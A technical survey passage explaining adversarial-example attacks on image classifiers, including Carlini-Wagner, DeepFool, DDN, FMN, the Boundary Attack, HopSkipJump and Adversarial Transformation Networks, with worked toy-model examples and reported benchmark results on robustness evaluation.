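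For target C with κ = 0, the highest-scoring other class near (0, 0) is A, so the margin is 4 − 4x2. Until it reaches the boundary, the attack minimises x2² + c(4 − 4x2), which has its minimum at x2 = 2c. With c = 0.25 the attack stops halfway to the boundary, at x2 = 0.5, and it first reaches the boundary when c = 0.5. For target B the attack minimises x1² + c(1 − 0.5x1), which has its minimum at x1 = c/4, so it needs c = 8 to reach the boundary at x1 = 2.

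No single c suits both targets, so the attack uses binary search to find a value for each case, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In their experiments on the choice of loss, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. A c that is too large would do no harm in the toy model, but in a deep network it makes the first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, and the result is often further from the original input than necessary.

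Raising κ to 2 moves the answer for C from (0, 1) to (0, 1.5) and raises C's probability from 0.42 to 0.84. Giving B the same lead would require x1 = 6 instead of 2.

Clipping pixels to the allowed range can disrupt an optimiser that uses momentum, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w instead. They also rounded the result to whole brightness levels. Because the perturbations are so small, this rounding can undo the attack. A search that changes one pixel value at a time then restores it.

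Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions for f, on MNIST with random targets. The margin loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average distance was 3.47 for the margin loss and 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three losses based on differences or thresholds in the probabilities succeeded only 44 to 55 per cent of the time. The paper's text calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven. It did have the largest average distance among the losses that always succeeded, but the three probability-based losses were much less reliable.

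Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by how the slope of a probability changes as the input moves. In the toy model, the slope of C's probability along x2 is 0.05 at the clean input and 0.98 at the boundary, so a c large enough to start the attack is nearly nineteen times too large by the end. The margin's slope has magnitude 4 at both points. In real networks, the probability's slope grew far more, and the average c for one of the losses was about a million.

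### Trying every target

An attacker can make the targeted attack untargeted by running it against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. In the toy model, this finds the true minimum distance of 1, whereas the untargeted gradient path ended at 1.24.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the target matters in real networks. These are the average L2 distances for their attack, which succeeded on every image:

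| Data | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target class requires a perturbation about twice as large as the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio would probably be larger if the researchers had tried all 999 targets per image instead of sampling 100.

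A complete search takes more computation as the number of classes grows, so testers look for shortcuts such as Croce and Hein's limit of nine targets. A shortcut can miss the nearest boundary. In the toy model, a search that tried only the highest-scoring wrong class would choose B, whose boundary is twice as far away as the nearest one.

A single step is rarely enough for a targeted attack on a large model. When Carlini and Wagner used randomly chosen ImageNet classes as targets, one sign step succeeded on 2 per cent of images, even though they searched for the best step size for each image, while iterated sign steps succeeded on 99 per cent.

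### Defensive distillation

The best-known use of the Carlini-Wagner attack was against defensive distillation, which had seemed one of the strongest defences of its time. Its original tests reported that it cut the success of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature.
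2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again with temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger to make up for the division, and they stay large once the division is removed. With T = 100, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then often rounds to zero, as in the toy model with its logits multiplied by 200.

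Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already broken defensive distillation on MNIST by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes to a standard attack. They reached the chosen target on 96.4 per cent of images while changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. Their later margin-based attack does not use the softmax, and it succeeded on every image for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

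Distillation did force the attack to change inputs somewhat more, raising the average L2 distance for a random target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had no visible effect on the distance (the correlation was −0.05), while it made an older attack fail more and more often. The higher temperature made adversarial examples harder for weak attacks to find without moving them further from the original inputs.

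The confidence parameter κ gave Carlini and Wagner a second way to attack the distilled model, without using its gradients. They first trained two ordinary MNIST models on separate halves of the data and made adversarial examples on one of them. The share that transferred to the other model rose steadily with κ and came close to 100 per cent at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled model required κ = 40.

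### Why cross-entropy stalls in targeted transfer

Transfer to a particular wrong class is much harder than transfer to any wrong class, and by 2020 the leading methods trained extra classifiers or generators for every target. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that simple iterated attacks looked weak mainly because researchers stopped them too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They also proposed a simpler loss, the target's logit with its sign reversed:

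logit loss = −z_t

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images at a budget of 16/255. All the attacks used momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. Of these additions, only the resizing and padding helped much on its own. The figures are the percentages of images that the second model put in the chosen class:

| Surrogate and model under attack | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
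|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | Logit | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 |

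On the first pair, the two losses are 2.4 percentage points apart after 20 steps and 30 points apart after 300, so the usual short test would have missed almost all of the difference. The choice of models matters at least as much as the loss, and more steps did not make Inception v3 easy to attack.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the stall to the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit. For cross-entropy, this derivative is −1 + p_t, which approaches zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target. In the toy model with target C, it is −0.987 at (0, 0), −0.024 at (0, 2) and −0.0005 at (0, 3). For the logit loss, the derivative is −1 everywhere, so the attack keeps pushing the input into the target's region long after the surrogate misclassifies it.

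This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the attacks take sign steps, and a tiny gradient has the same signs as a large one unless rounding turns it into zero. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner margin both use part of each step to lower the other classes' logits. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the margin loss did about 20 per cent worse on average than the plain logit loss, and Zhao and colleagues suggested that suppressing the other classes may limit how much the target's logit rises.

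*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the margin between the target's logit and its rivals' logits for 50 adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly in the first few steps, whereas with the logit loss it kept growing, even though the rivals' logits also rose. One of the paper's remedies is to keep cross-entropy but divide the logits by a temperature, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against distillation. The best temperature depends on the surrogate. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) rescales the logits by a method meant to avoid having to choose one, and reports higher success than with the logit loss.

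## Moving to the decision boundary: DeepFool and the Boundary Attack

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, usually takes no more than three steps per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack can take thousands of gradient steps. At each step, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every rival class and moves straight to the nearest one.

### The distance to a linear boundary

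Suppose for now that every logit is a linear function of the input. Let y be the correct class and k a rival, and write

gap_k = z_y(x) − z_k(x)

w_k = gradient of z_k − gradient of z_y

The gap is positive while the model prefers y to k, and the boundary between the two classes lies where the gap is zero. A perturbation δ lowers the gap by w_k · δ, the sum of the products of their components. For a given length of δ, this sum is largest when δ points along w_k, and it then equals ‖w_k‖ times ‖δ‖. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is therefore

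δ_k = gap_k w_k / ‖w_k‖², with length gap_k / ‖w_k‖

In the toy model at (0, 0), this gives:

| Rival class | Logit gap | Gradient difference | Its norm | Distance | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| C | 4 | (0, 4) | 4 | 1 | (0, 1) |

DeepFool moves the input toward class C, although B is the runner-up. Because the toy model's logits are linear, one step lands exactly on the boundary, at the minimum distance of 1. Following the gradient of the loss on A led to longer perturbations.

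This calculation uses the logits rather than the probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 200 multiplies both the gap and the gradient difference by 200, so the distance stays the same. Apart from rounding error, DeepFool is therefore unaffected by the overconfidence that gives PGD a zero gradient.

The same argument works for other norms. Under L-infinity, the attack divides the gap by the sum of the absolute values of w_k's components, then moves each input component by that amount in the direction of the sign of the corresponding component of w_k. If the gap is 5 and w_k is (3, 4), the L2 perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. The L-infinity perturbation is (0.714, 0.714), whose largest component is smaller than the L2 perturbation's 0.8.

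### Repeating the step on a real network

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool treats the logits as linear only around the current point and corrects itself as it goes:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point.
2. For each rival class, divide the gap by the norm of the gradient difference.
3. Move to the estimated boundary of the class with the smallest result.
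4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. If the input is a single feature that starts at 1 and the gap is 2/x − 1, the boundary is at x = 2. The first three steps move the input to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Further steps would approach the boundary without ever crossing it, so the method needs the extra 2 per cent. Increasing the total perturbation by that amount after the third step moves the input to 2.012, just inside the wrong class.

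If the gap is instead 4 − x², which also reaches zero at 2, it shrinks faster than its initial slope suggests. The first step overshoots to 2.5, where the label has already changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation 50% larger than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believed that its answers were good approximations.

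### DeepFool against the fast gradient sign method

To compare attacks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the result over the test images:

| Classifier | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Optimisation attack of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
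| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not tested |

On the first MNIST network, the sign step's perturbation was as large as the digit itself. DeepFool took four to ten times as long as a sign step, but was at least thirty times faster than the 2013 attack and found slightly smaller perturbations than that attack did.

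The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, which is built for the L-infinity norm. It changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes the perturbation large in L2. It also had to use one perturbation size for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled 90 per cent of the images, so easily fooled images were changed as much as difficult ones. When the researchers measured both attacks in L-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations on the four smaller networks were about two to three times smaller than the sign method's, compared with about four to five times smaller in L2.

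They also trained each of these four networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples. With examples from DeepFool, robustness rose by about half on MNIST and by about 40 per cent for the Network in Network model. Training on sign-step examples sometimes lowered robustness, and it raised the Network in Network model's error on clean images from 11.5 to 21.2 per cent. The researchers suspected that the sign step's perturbations were too large. When they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 or 3 before training, robustness also fell. Some of the enlarged perturbations turned a handwritten 1 into a 7, so the original label was no longer right. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool, which may have favoured the networks trained on its examples.

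### Where DeepFool falls short

The smallest L2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations had both properties on a CIFAR-10 network. They gradually shrank the perturbations of 1,000 images. Most still fooled the network until they were about 10 per cent shorter, so DeepFool had typically moved the images farther than necessary, even along its own direction. The perturbations also often failed to meet the boundary at a right angle.

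Their remedy is to let DeepFool reach the boundary and then keep only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to it:

δ ← (δ · w / ‖w‖²) w, with w measured at the boundary point

In the toy model, the path of small gradient steps reached C at (0.74, 1). At that point, w is (0, 4), and the projection gives (0, 1), the true minimum. On a curved boundary, the projected point may fall back into the correct class, so the attack alternates between gradient steps and projection. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while gradient computations rose from 14 to 32.

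Errors of this kind can badly distort estimates of robustness. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) tested the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. DeepFool's successful perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for the paper's own attack. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the model was 93.1 per cent accurate against DeepFool alone, but 67.3 per cent accurate when the best of three attacks was used for each image. The problem also affects undefended models. At a budget of 0.5, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was 38.3 per cent accurate against DeepFool and 0.2 per cent accurate against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

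### Three later minimum-distance attacks

DeepFool steps towards the boundary near its current point, and nothing in that step keeps it close to the clean input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, add a pull towards the clean input. Their attack, FAB, later one of the four in AutoAttack, estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does, but projects both the current point and the clean input onto it and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Suppose the toy attack has reached (0.5, 0.5). The current point projects to (0.5, 1), half a unit away, and the clean input projects to (0, 1), one unit away. The clean input's projection gets a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or a third, so the attack moves to (0.33, 1) instead of (0.5, 1). (FAB also caps this weight and steps slightly past the estimated boundary.) After finding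 a wrong label, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the clean input and continues from there. At the end, a short search along the straight line to the clean input brings the best result closer to it. Since the output is a distance for each image, one run gives the model's accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack by Rony and colleagues follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as PGD does, but adjusts the budget at each step instead of estimating the distance to the boundary. If the current point fools the model, the attack shrinks the budget by 5 per cent; otherwise, it enlarges the budget by 5 per cent. It then takes a step and rescales the perturbation to the new budget. In the toy model, PGD with an L2 budget of 1.1 slid along the edge of the allowed region and entered C at (0.46, 1). From there, DDN would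 keep shrinking the budget and end near (0.05, 1), just over 1 from the clean input. DDN also removes the Carlini-Wagner constant c, whose best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images.

| Data | Attack | Success | Mean L2 norm | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.97 | 98 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 |
| | DDN | 100% | 1.46 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 25 |
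| | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| | DDN | 100% | 0.150 | 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| | DDN | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |

For 1,000 ImageNet images, the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours and DDN with 100 steps took about ten minutes. DeepFool's median perturbation size on ImageNet was 0.27, lower than DDN's 0.32. This may be because DDN rounds the image to whole brightness levels at every step, which matters more when perturbations are this small.

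DDN works only with the L2 norm. The fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. *HO-FMN* (2024) explains that FMN starts with no limit on the perturbation so that it can explore freely. It then alternates between adjusting the limit, which it lowers as long as the input fools the model, and moving the perturbation towards the wrong class within that limit. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in the three added norms, and perturbations about the same size as those of the best attacks in L2.

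### The AttackBench rankings

Each of these papers tested its attack with its own models, settings and number of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image.

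The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result any of the attacks found for each image. A model's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, and a better attack makes it fall at smaller budgets. An attack scores 100 per cent if its accuracy curve matches the one from the best results, and 0 if it finds nothing within the range those results cover. The best results give only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would fool the model, so a high score does not prove that an attack is close to that minimum.

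On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first with an average score of 92.9 per cent over five models. Targeted Auto-PGD, which tries several wrong classes and keeps the closest result, scored 92.2 per cent, and FMN came fifth at 90.8. DeepFool was among the worst, at 40.6 per cent in one software library and 32.3 in another. DDN also came first on ImageNet.

In L-infinity, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 per cent on ImageNet. DeepFool scored 46.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, below the 62.9 per cent for a single sign step. The sign step now had its own budget for each image, which removed one of its handicaps in the 2015 comparison. Four of the five models also had defences, whereas the networks tested in 2015 had none.

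The averages hide large differences between models. These are L2 scores on three of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 0.9 |

FAB does badly only on the model in the last column. Without that model, this version of FAB would average 94.0 per cent, close to DDN's 95.3, but with it the average drops to 75.4. FAB and DeepFool still fooled the model on at least 98 per cent of the images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. This is probably because both use the gradient to calculate how far to move, so a misleading gradient makes them move much too far, whereas DDN and Auto-PGD use only its direction. Croce and Hein had described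 FAB as robust to hidden gradients because rescaling the logits does not affect it. That argument covers overconfident models, but not every way of hiding a gradient.

The rankings don't account for how little computation DeepFool needs. On the adversarially trained model, it used 57 forward and 56 backward passes, while DDN used 999 of each. The limit of 2,000 passes also cut the Carlini-Wagner attack well below its usual length. The benchmark is not wholly independent, since Rony and Pintor, who were first authors on the DDN and FMN papers, also co-wrote the benchmark, but its code has been released.

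Implementation details sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Auto-PGD scored 95.9 per cent in L2 on ImageNet in one library and 36.2 per cent in the original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while the library used the DLR loss by default.

### The Boundary Attack

All these attacks need gradients. Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for attackers who can see only the model's predicted labels. Labels don't show which way to move from a clean input, so the attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the clean one.

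For an untargeted attack, the starting point is an image of random noise, redrawn if the model happens to give it the clean image's label. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model puts in the target class. Each step then has two parts:

1. Move sideways. Draw a random direction, take a short step along it and adjust the result so that its distance from the clean input stays the same.
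2. Move inwards. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the clean input, and keep the new point if the label is still wrong there.

If either part restores the correct label, the attack goes back to the previous point and draws another direction.

Suppose the attack on the toy model starts at (1, 2), in C's region. Moving inwards brings it to the boundary at (0.5, 1), which is 1.12 from the clean input. A sideways move to (0.70, 0.87) lands in A, so the attack rejects it. A move the other way, to (0.30, 1.08), stays in C, and from there the attack can move inwards to (0.28, 1), which is 1.04 away. Repeating these steps brings it ever closer to (0, 1).

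The attack adjusts the lengths of both moves to the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways move, about half of the random sideways moves should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward moves when too many of them fail, and it finishes when their length is close to zero.

The starting point can affect the result. If the toy attack starts at (4, 0), in B's region, it moves inwards to (2, 0) and stays there, because every short sideways move from that point leads back into A. The perturbation it finds is then twice the minimum length. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on one real image and found two groups of perturbations, with similar lengths in both. On that image, the starting point affected which perturbation the attack found much more than how long it was.

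### How close it gets, and at what cost

Brendel and colleagues measured the squared L2 norm of each perturbation, divided it by the number of values in the image and took the median over the test images. The table gives the results in millionths:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
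| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

These distances are squared. Taking square roots, the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 28 per cent longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and about a third shorter on ResNet-50. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence for the Boundary Attack than they seem, because DeepFool found smaller perturbations than both attacks on all three networks. Rony and colleagues also found the Carlini-Wagner attack weaker than DeepFool on ImageNet. When the Boundary Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack had to reach a particular wrong class, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were between 5 and 32 per cent longer on all three models tested.

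The Boundary Attack pays for its lack of information in calls to the model. To attack ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, the researchers counted:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Most of the 1.2 million calls go into the last small reductions in distance, so an attacker who only wants a change that people will not notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 calls, a person would see only a cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

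Defensive distillation hides a model's gradient, but this does not stop the Boundary Attack, which does not use the gradient. The attack's typical perturbation was 8 per cent longer on the distilled model than on the ordinary one for MNIST, and about 50 per cent longer for CIFAR-10. The fast gradient method failed on both distilled models.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They used only the name each model returned. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet models, but most were far larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

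### Estimating a gradient from labels

Wiyatno and colleagues attribute the Boundary Attack's long running time to its brute-force search, which draws random directions and discards those that fail. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that also uses the failed directions. At a point on the boundary, small moves in some directions give the wrong label and small moves in others give the correct one. Each result provides only one bit of information, so the attack combines them to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

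The attack draws many small random vectors u_1, u_2, ..., u_n, adds each to the boundary point and asks for the label. It sets s_i to +1 if the label is wrong and to −1 if it is correct, and then averages:

estimated direction = (s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + ... + s_n u_n) / n

Take the point (0.5, 1) on the toy model's boundary with C, and four vectors that differ only in direction:

| Vector (scaled to length 1) | Label | Sign | Contribution |
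|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | C | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | C | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | A | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | A | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (−0.1, 0.7), which is about 8 degrees from (0, 1), the direction in which the gap between A and C closes fastest. An image has far more components, so a useful estimate needs many more queries.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the full HopSkipJump procedure. The attack adds random noise to the clean image until the label changes, then uses binary search between the two images to find the decision boundary. It estimates which direction to move from there, takes a step that way, and repeats the search and the estimate from the new point.

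The step takes the input further from the clean one, but the search that follows brings it closer than it was before the step. From (0.5, 1), a step of length 1 along the estimated direction goes to (0.36, 1.99). The straight line from there to the clean input at (0, 0) crosses the boundary at (0.18, 1), which is 1.02 from the clean input, compared with 1.12 for the previous boundary point. The search finds the crossing to within 0.002 in about ten queries, because each query halves the interval that contains it.

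Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. *Back in Black* reports that it also had a higher success rate and smaller median perturbations than the Boundary Attack, and that it did better against several defences on MNIST when both attacks had the same number of queries.

### Starting on the wrong side

Brendel and colleagues wrote that starting from a large perturbation and reducing it "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks". The usual description of a direction method, which takes a clean input and moves it, doesn't fit this approach well. In the Dalmatian example, the attack moves the Dalmatian image toward the clean picture of the cat, which stays fixed.

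The description "moving an input along a chosen direction" should include attacks that start on the wrong side of the decision boundary, such as the Boundary Attack. This attack solves the same smallest-perturbation problem as DeepFool, and its output is still x + δ(x). The starting point does not cleanly separate the other attacks either. PGD usually begins at a random point near the clean input, and FAB can do the same when it restarts. DDN repeatedly crosses the boundary in both directions. If starting on the wrong side disqualified an attack, the same method could change category from one run to the next.

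Like other query-based attacks, the Boundary Attack counts as a direction method because it computes each perturbation from scratch. After 1.2 million calls to the model for one image, it starts again from noise on the next. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving it by learning, for a given model, which random directions to try. That version would reuse what it had learned across images, as a learned generator does, but it would still have to search for each perturbation.

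## Learning the mapping: Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer called their learned generator an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN). They focused on targeted white-box attacks and trained a separate network for each target class, so one ATN makes a classifier output "zebra" and another makes it output "volcano".

### The training objective

Let g be the generator, θ its weights and f a classifier that returns a list of probabilities. Training then solves

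minimise over θ: the sum over training inputs x of [ β L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x)) ]

L_X is the input loss, which measures how far the generator's output is from the original image. Baluja and Fischer used the L2 norm, though ideally the measure would match human perception. L_Y is the output loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the one the attacker wants. Without it, the generator would learn to copy its input. The weight β sets how heavily distance from the original image counts in the total loss, as c did in the optimisation attack of 2013.

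Baluja and Fischer used a reranking function, which changes the classifier's original output as little as possible, instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the target class and 0 for everything else. The function takes the list of probabilities y for the clean image, replaces the target's entry with α times the largest entry, where α is 1.5, and divides every entry by the new total so that the list sums to one. The output loss is the L2 distance between this list and the classifier's output for the generated image.

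Suppose a classifier ranks the digits for a picture of a 3 as 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 7, 6, 2. For an ATN that targets 7, the desired order is 7, 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 6, 2. The 7 moves to the front and the other digits keep their order. This should require a smaller change to the image than making the classifier rule out every digit except 7.

In the toy model, reranking towards C at (0, 0) gives:

| Class | Original probability | After raising C | After dividing by the total |
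|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.349 |
| B | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.013 | 1.082 | 0.523 |

The model gives exactly these probabilities at (0, 1.10). The ratio of A to B has not changed, so x1 stays the same, and x2 only has to rise until C is 1.5 times as probable as A. C's logit then exceeds A's by ln 1.5, or 0.41, so α has much the same role as the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter κ. A target probability of 1 would have pushed x2 up without limit.

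The output loss is lowest at x2 = 1.10 for every input that the toy model labels A, whatever its x1. With no penalty on distance from the original input, a perfect generator for target C would therefore keep x1 and set x2 to 1.10. This is a mapping because one rule covers all those inputs, although the perturbation varies between inputs.

The training loss also penalizes distance from the original image, with weight β. If both losses are squared distances, moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1.10) lowers the output loss from 0.42 to zero but adds a distance penalty of 1.21β. The move therefore reduces the total loss only if β is below about 0.34. The equivalent move for target B, to (2.81, 0), reduces it only if β is below about 0.027. Carlini and Wagner handled such differences by searching for a new c each time. An ATN uses a single β for its whole training set, so a value that works for easy images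 may penalize distance too heavily for the generator to learn large enough changes to difficult ones.

### What the attacker needs, and when

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a clean image through the classifier and rerank the resulting probabilities.
2. Run the same image through the generator, and the generator's output through the classifier.
3. Compute the input loss and the output loss.
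4. Pass the gradient of the output loss back through the classifier to the generated image, add the gradient of the input loss, and continue back through the generator.
5. Update the generator's weights and leave the classifier's weights alone.

The correct label appears nowhere in this list. The wanted answer comes from the classifier's own output, so the attacker can train on unlabelled images. (If the classifier gets a clean image wrong, the ATN learns to keep that wrong answer in second place.)

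The classifier, however, is used in every step. The gradient with respect to the generated image in step 4 is the same kind of input gradient that PGD uses. PGD would use it to change that image's pixels and then discard it, whereas ATN training uses it to update weights that will also be applied to later images.

After training, the attacker needs only the generator. If the generator is not much larger than the classifier, one forward pass through it should take less time than the fast gradient sign method, which needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. This comparison excludes the time spent training the generator. *AuraMask* (2026), a set of tools for making image filters that defeat facial recognition, uses ATNs because a filter then needs one pass and no access to the recognition model.

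Baluja and Fischer also suggested, but did not test, training an ATN without the classifier's gradients by using the classifier's outputs as a reward signal.

### A perturbation or a redrawn image

An ATN can produce its output in two forms. A perturbation ATN, or P-ATN, adds something to the original:

g(x) = tanh(x + G(x))

G is the network itself, and tanh keeps every output value between −1 and 1, the classifier's input range. If G starts with small weights, its first perturbations are also small, and training can build on them. The tanh also slightly reduces the image's contrast. When G(x) is zero, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.46 and a pixel of 1 becomes 0.76, so G must also learn to restore the contrast.

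The other form regenerates the whole image. An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it as accurately as possible. Baluja and Fischer's "adversarial autoencoding" adds the output loss to that task, so the network learns to reconstruct the image with changes that lead the classifier to the target. The network cannot copy pixels directly from input to output, and any detail it fails to reproduce becomes part of the perturbation.

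### Success and legibility on MNIST

Baluja and Fischer tested the redrawing form on a small MNIST classifier with 98.6 per cent accuracy. They tried three generator architectures and three values of β, and for each combination they trained ten ATNs, one for each digit. The table gives the average share of test images that the classifier assigned to the target digit, leaving out images that it had already assigned to that digit:

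| Generator | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutions, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutions, then layers that enlarge the image | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Lowering β, the weight on distance from the original image, raises success for every architecture but makes the digits harder to recognise. Baluja and Fischer show this effect in pictures but do not report the size of the perturbations. Almost any method can succeed if large enough changes are allowed, so the 95.9 per cent success rate is hard to compare with the result of an attack that had a stated limit on perturbation size. At the other extreme, with β at 0.010, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the generators could turn into a 1.

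At the middle setting, most digits kept their shape. The generators mostly darkened faint strokes and left the large empty areas blank. When the target was 1, they often strengthened vertical lines. They did not produce the speckled noise seen in many earlier attacks.

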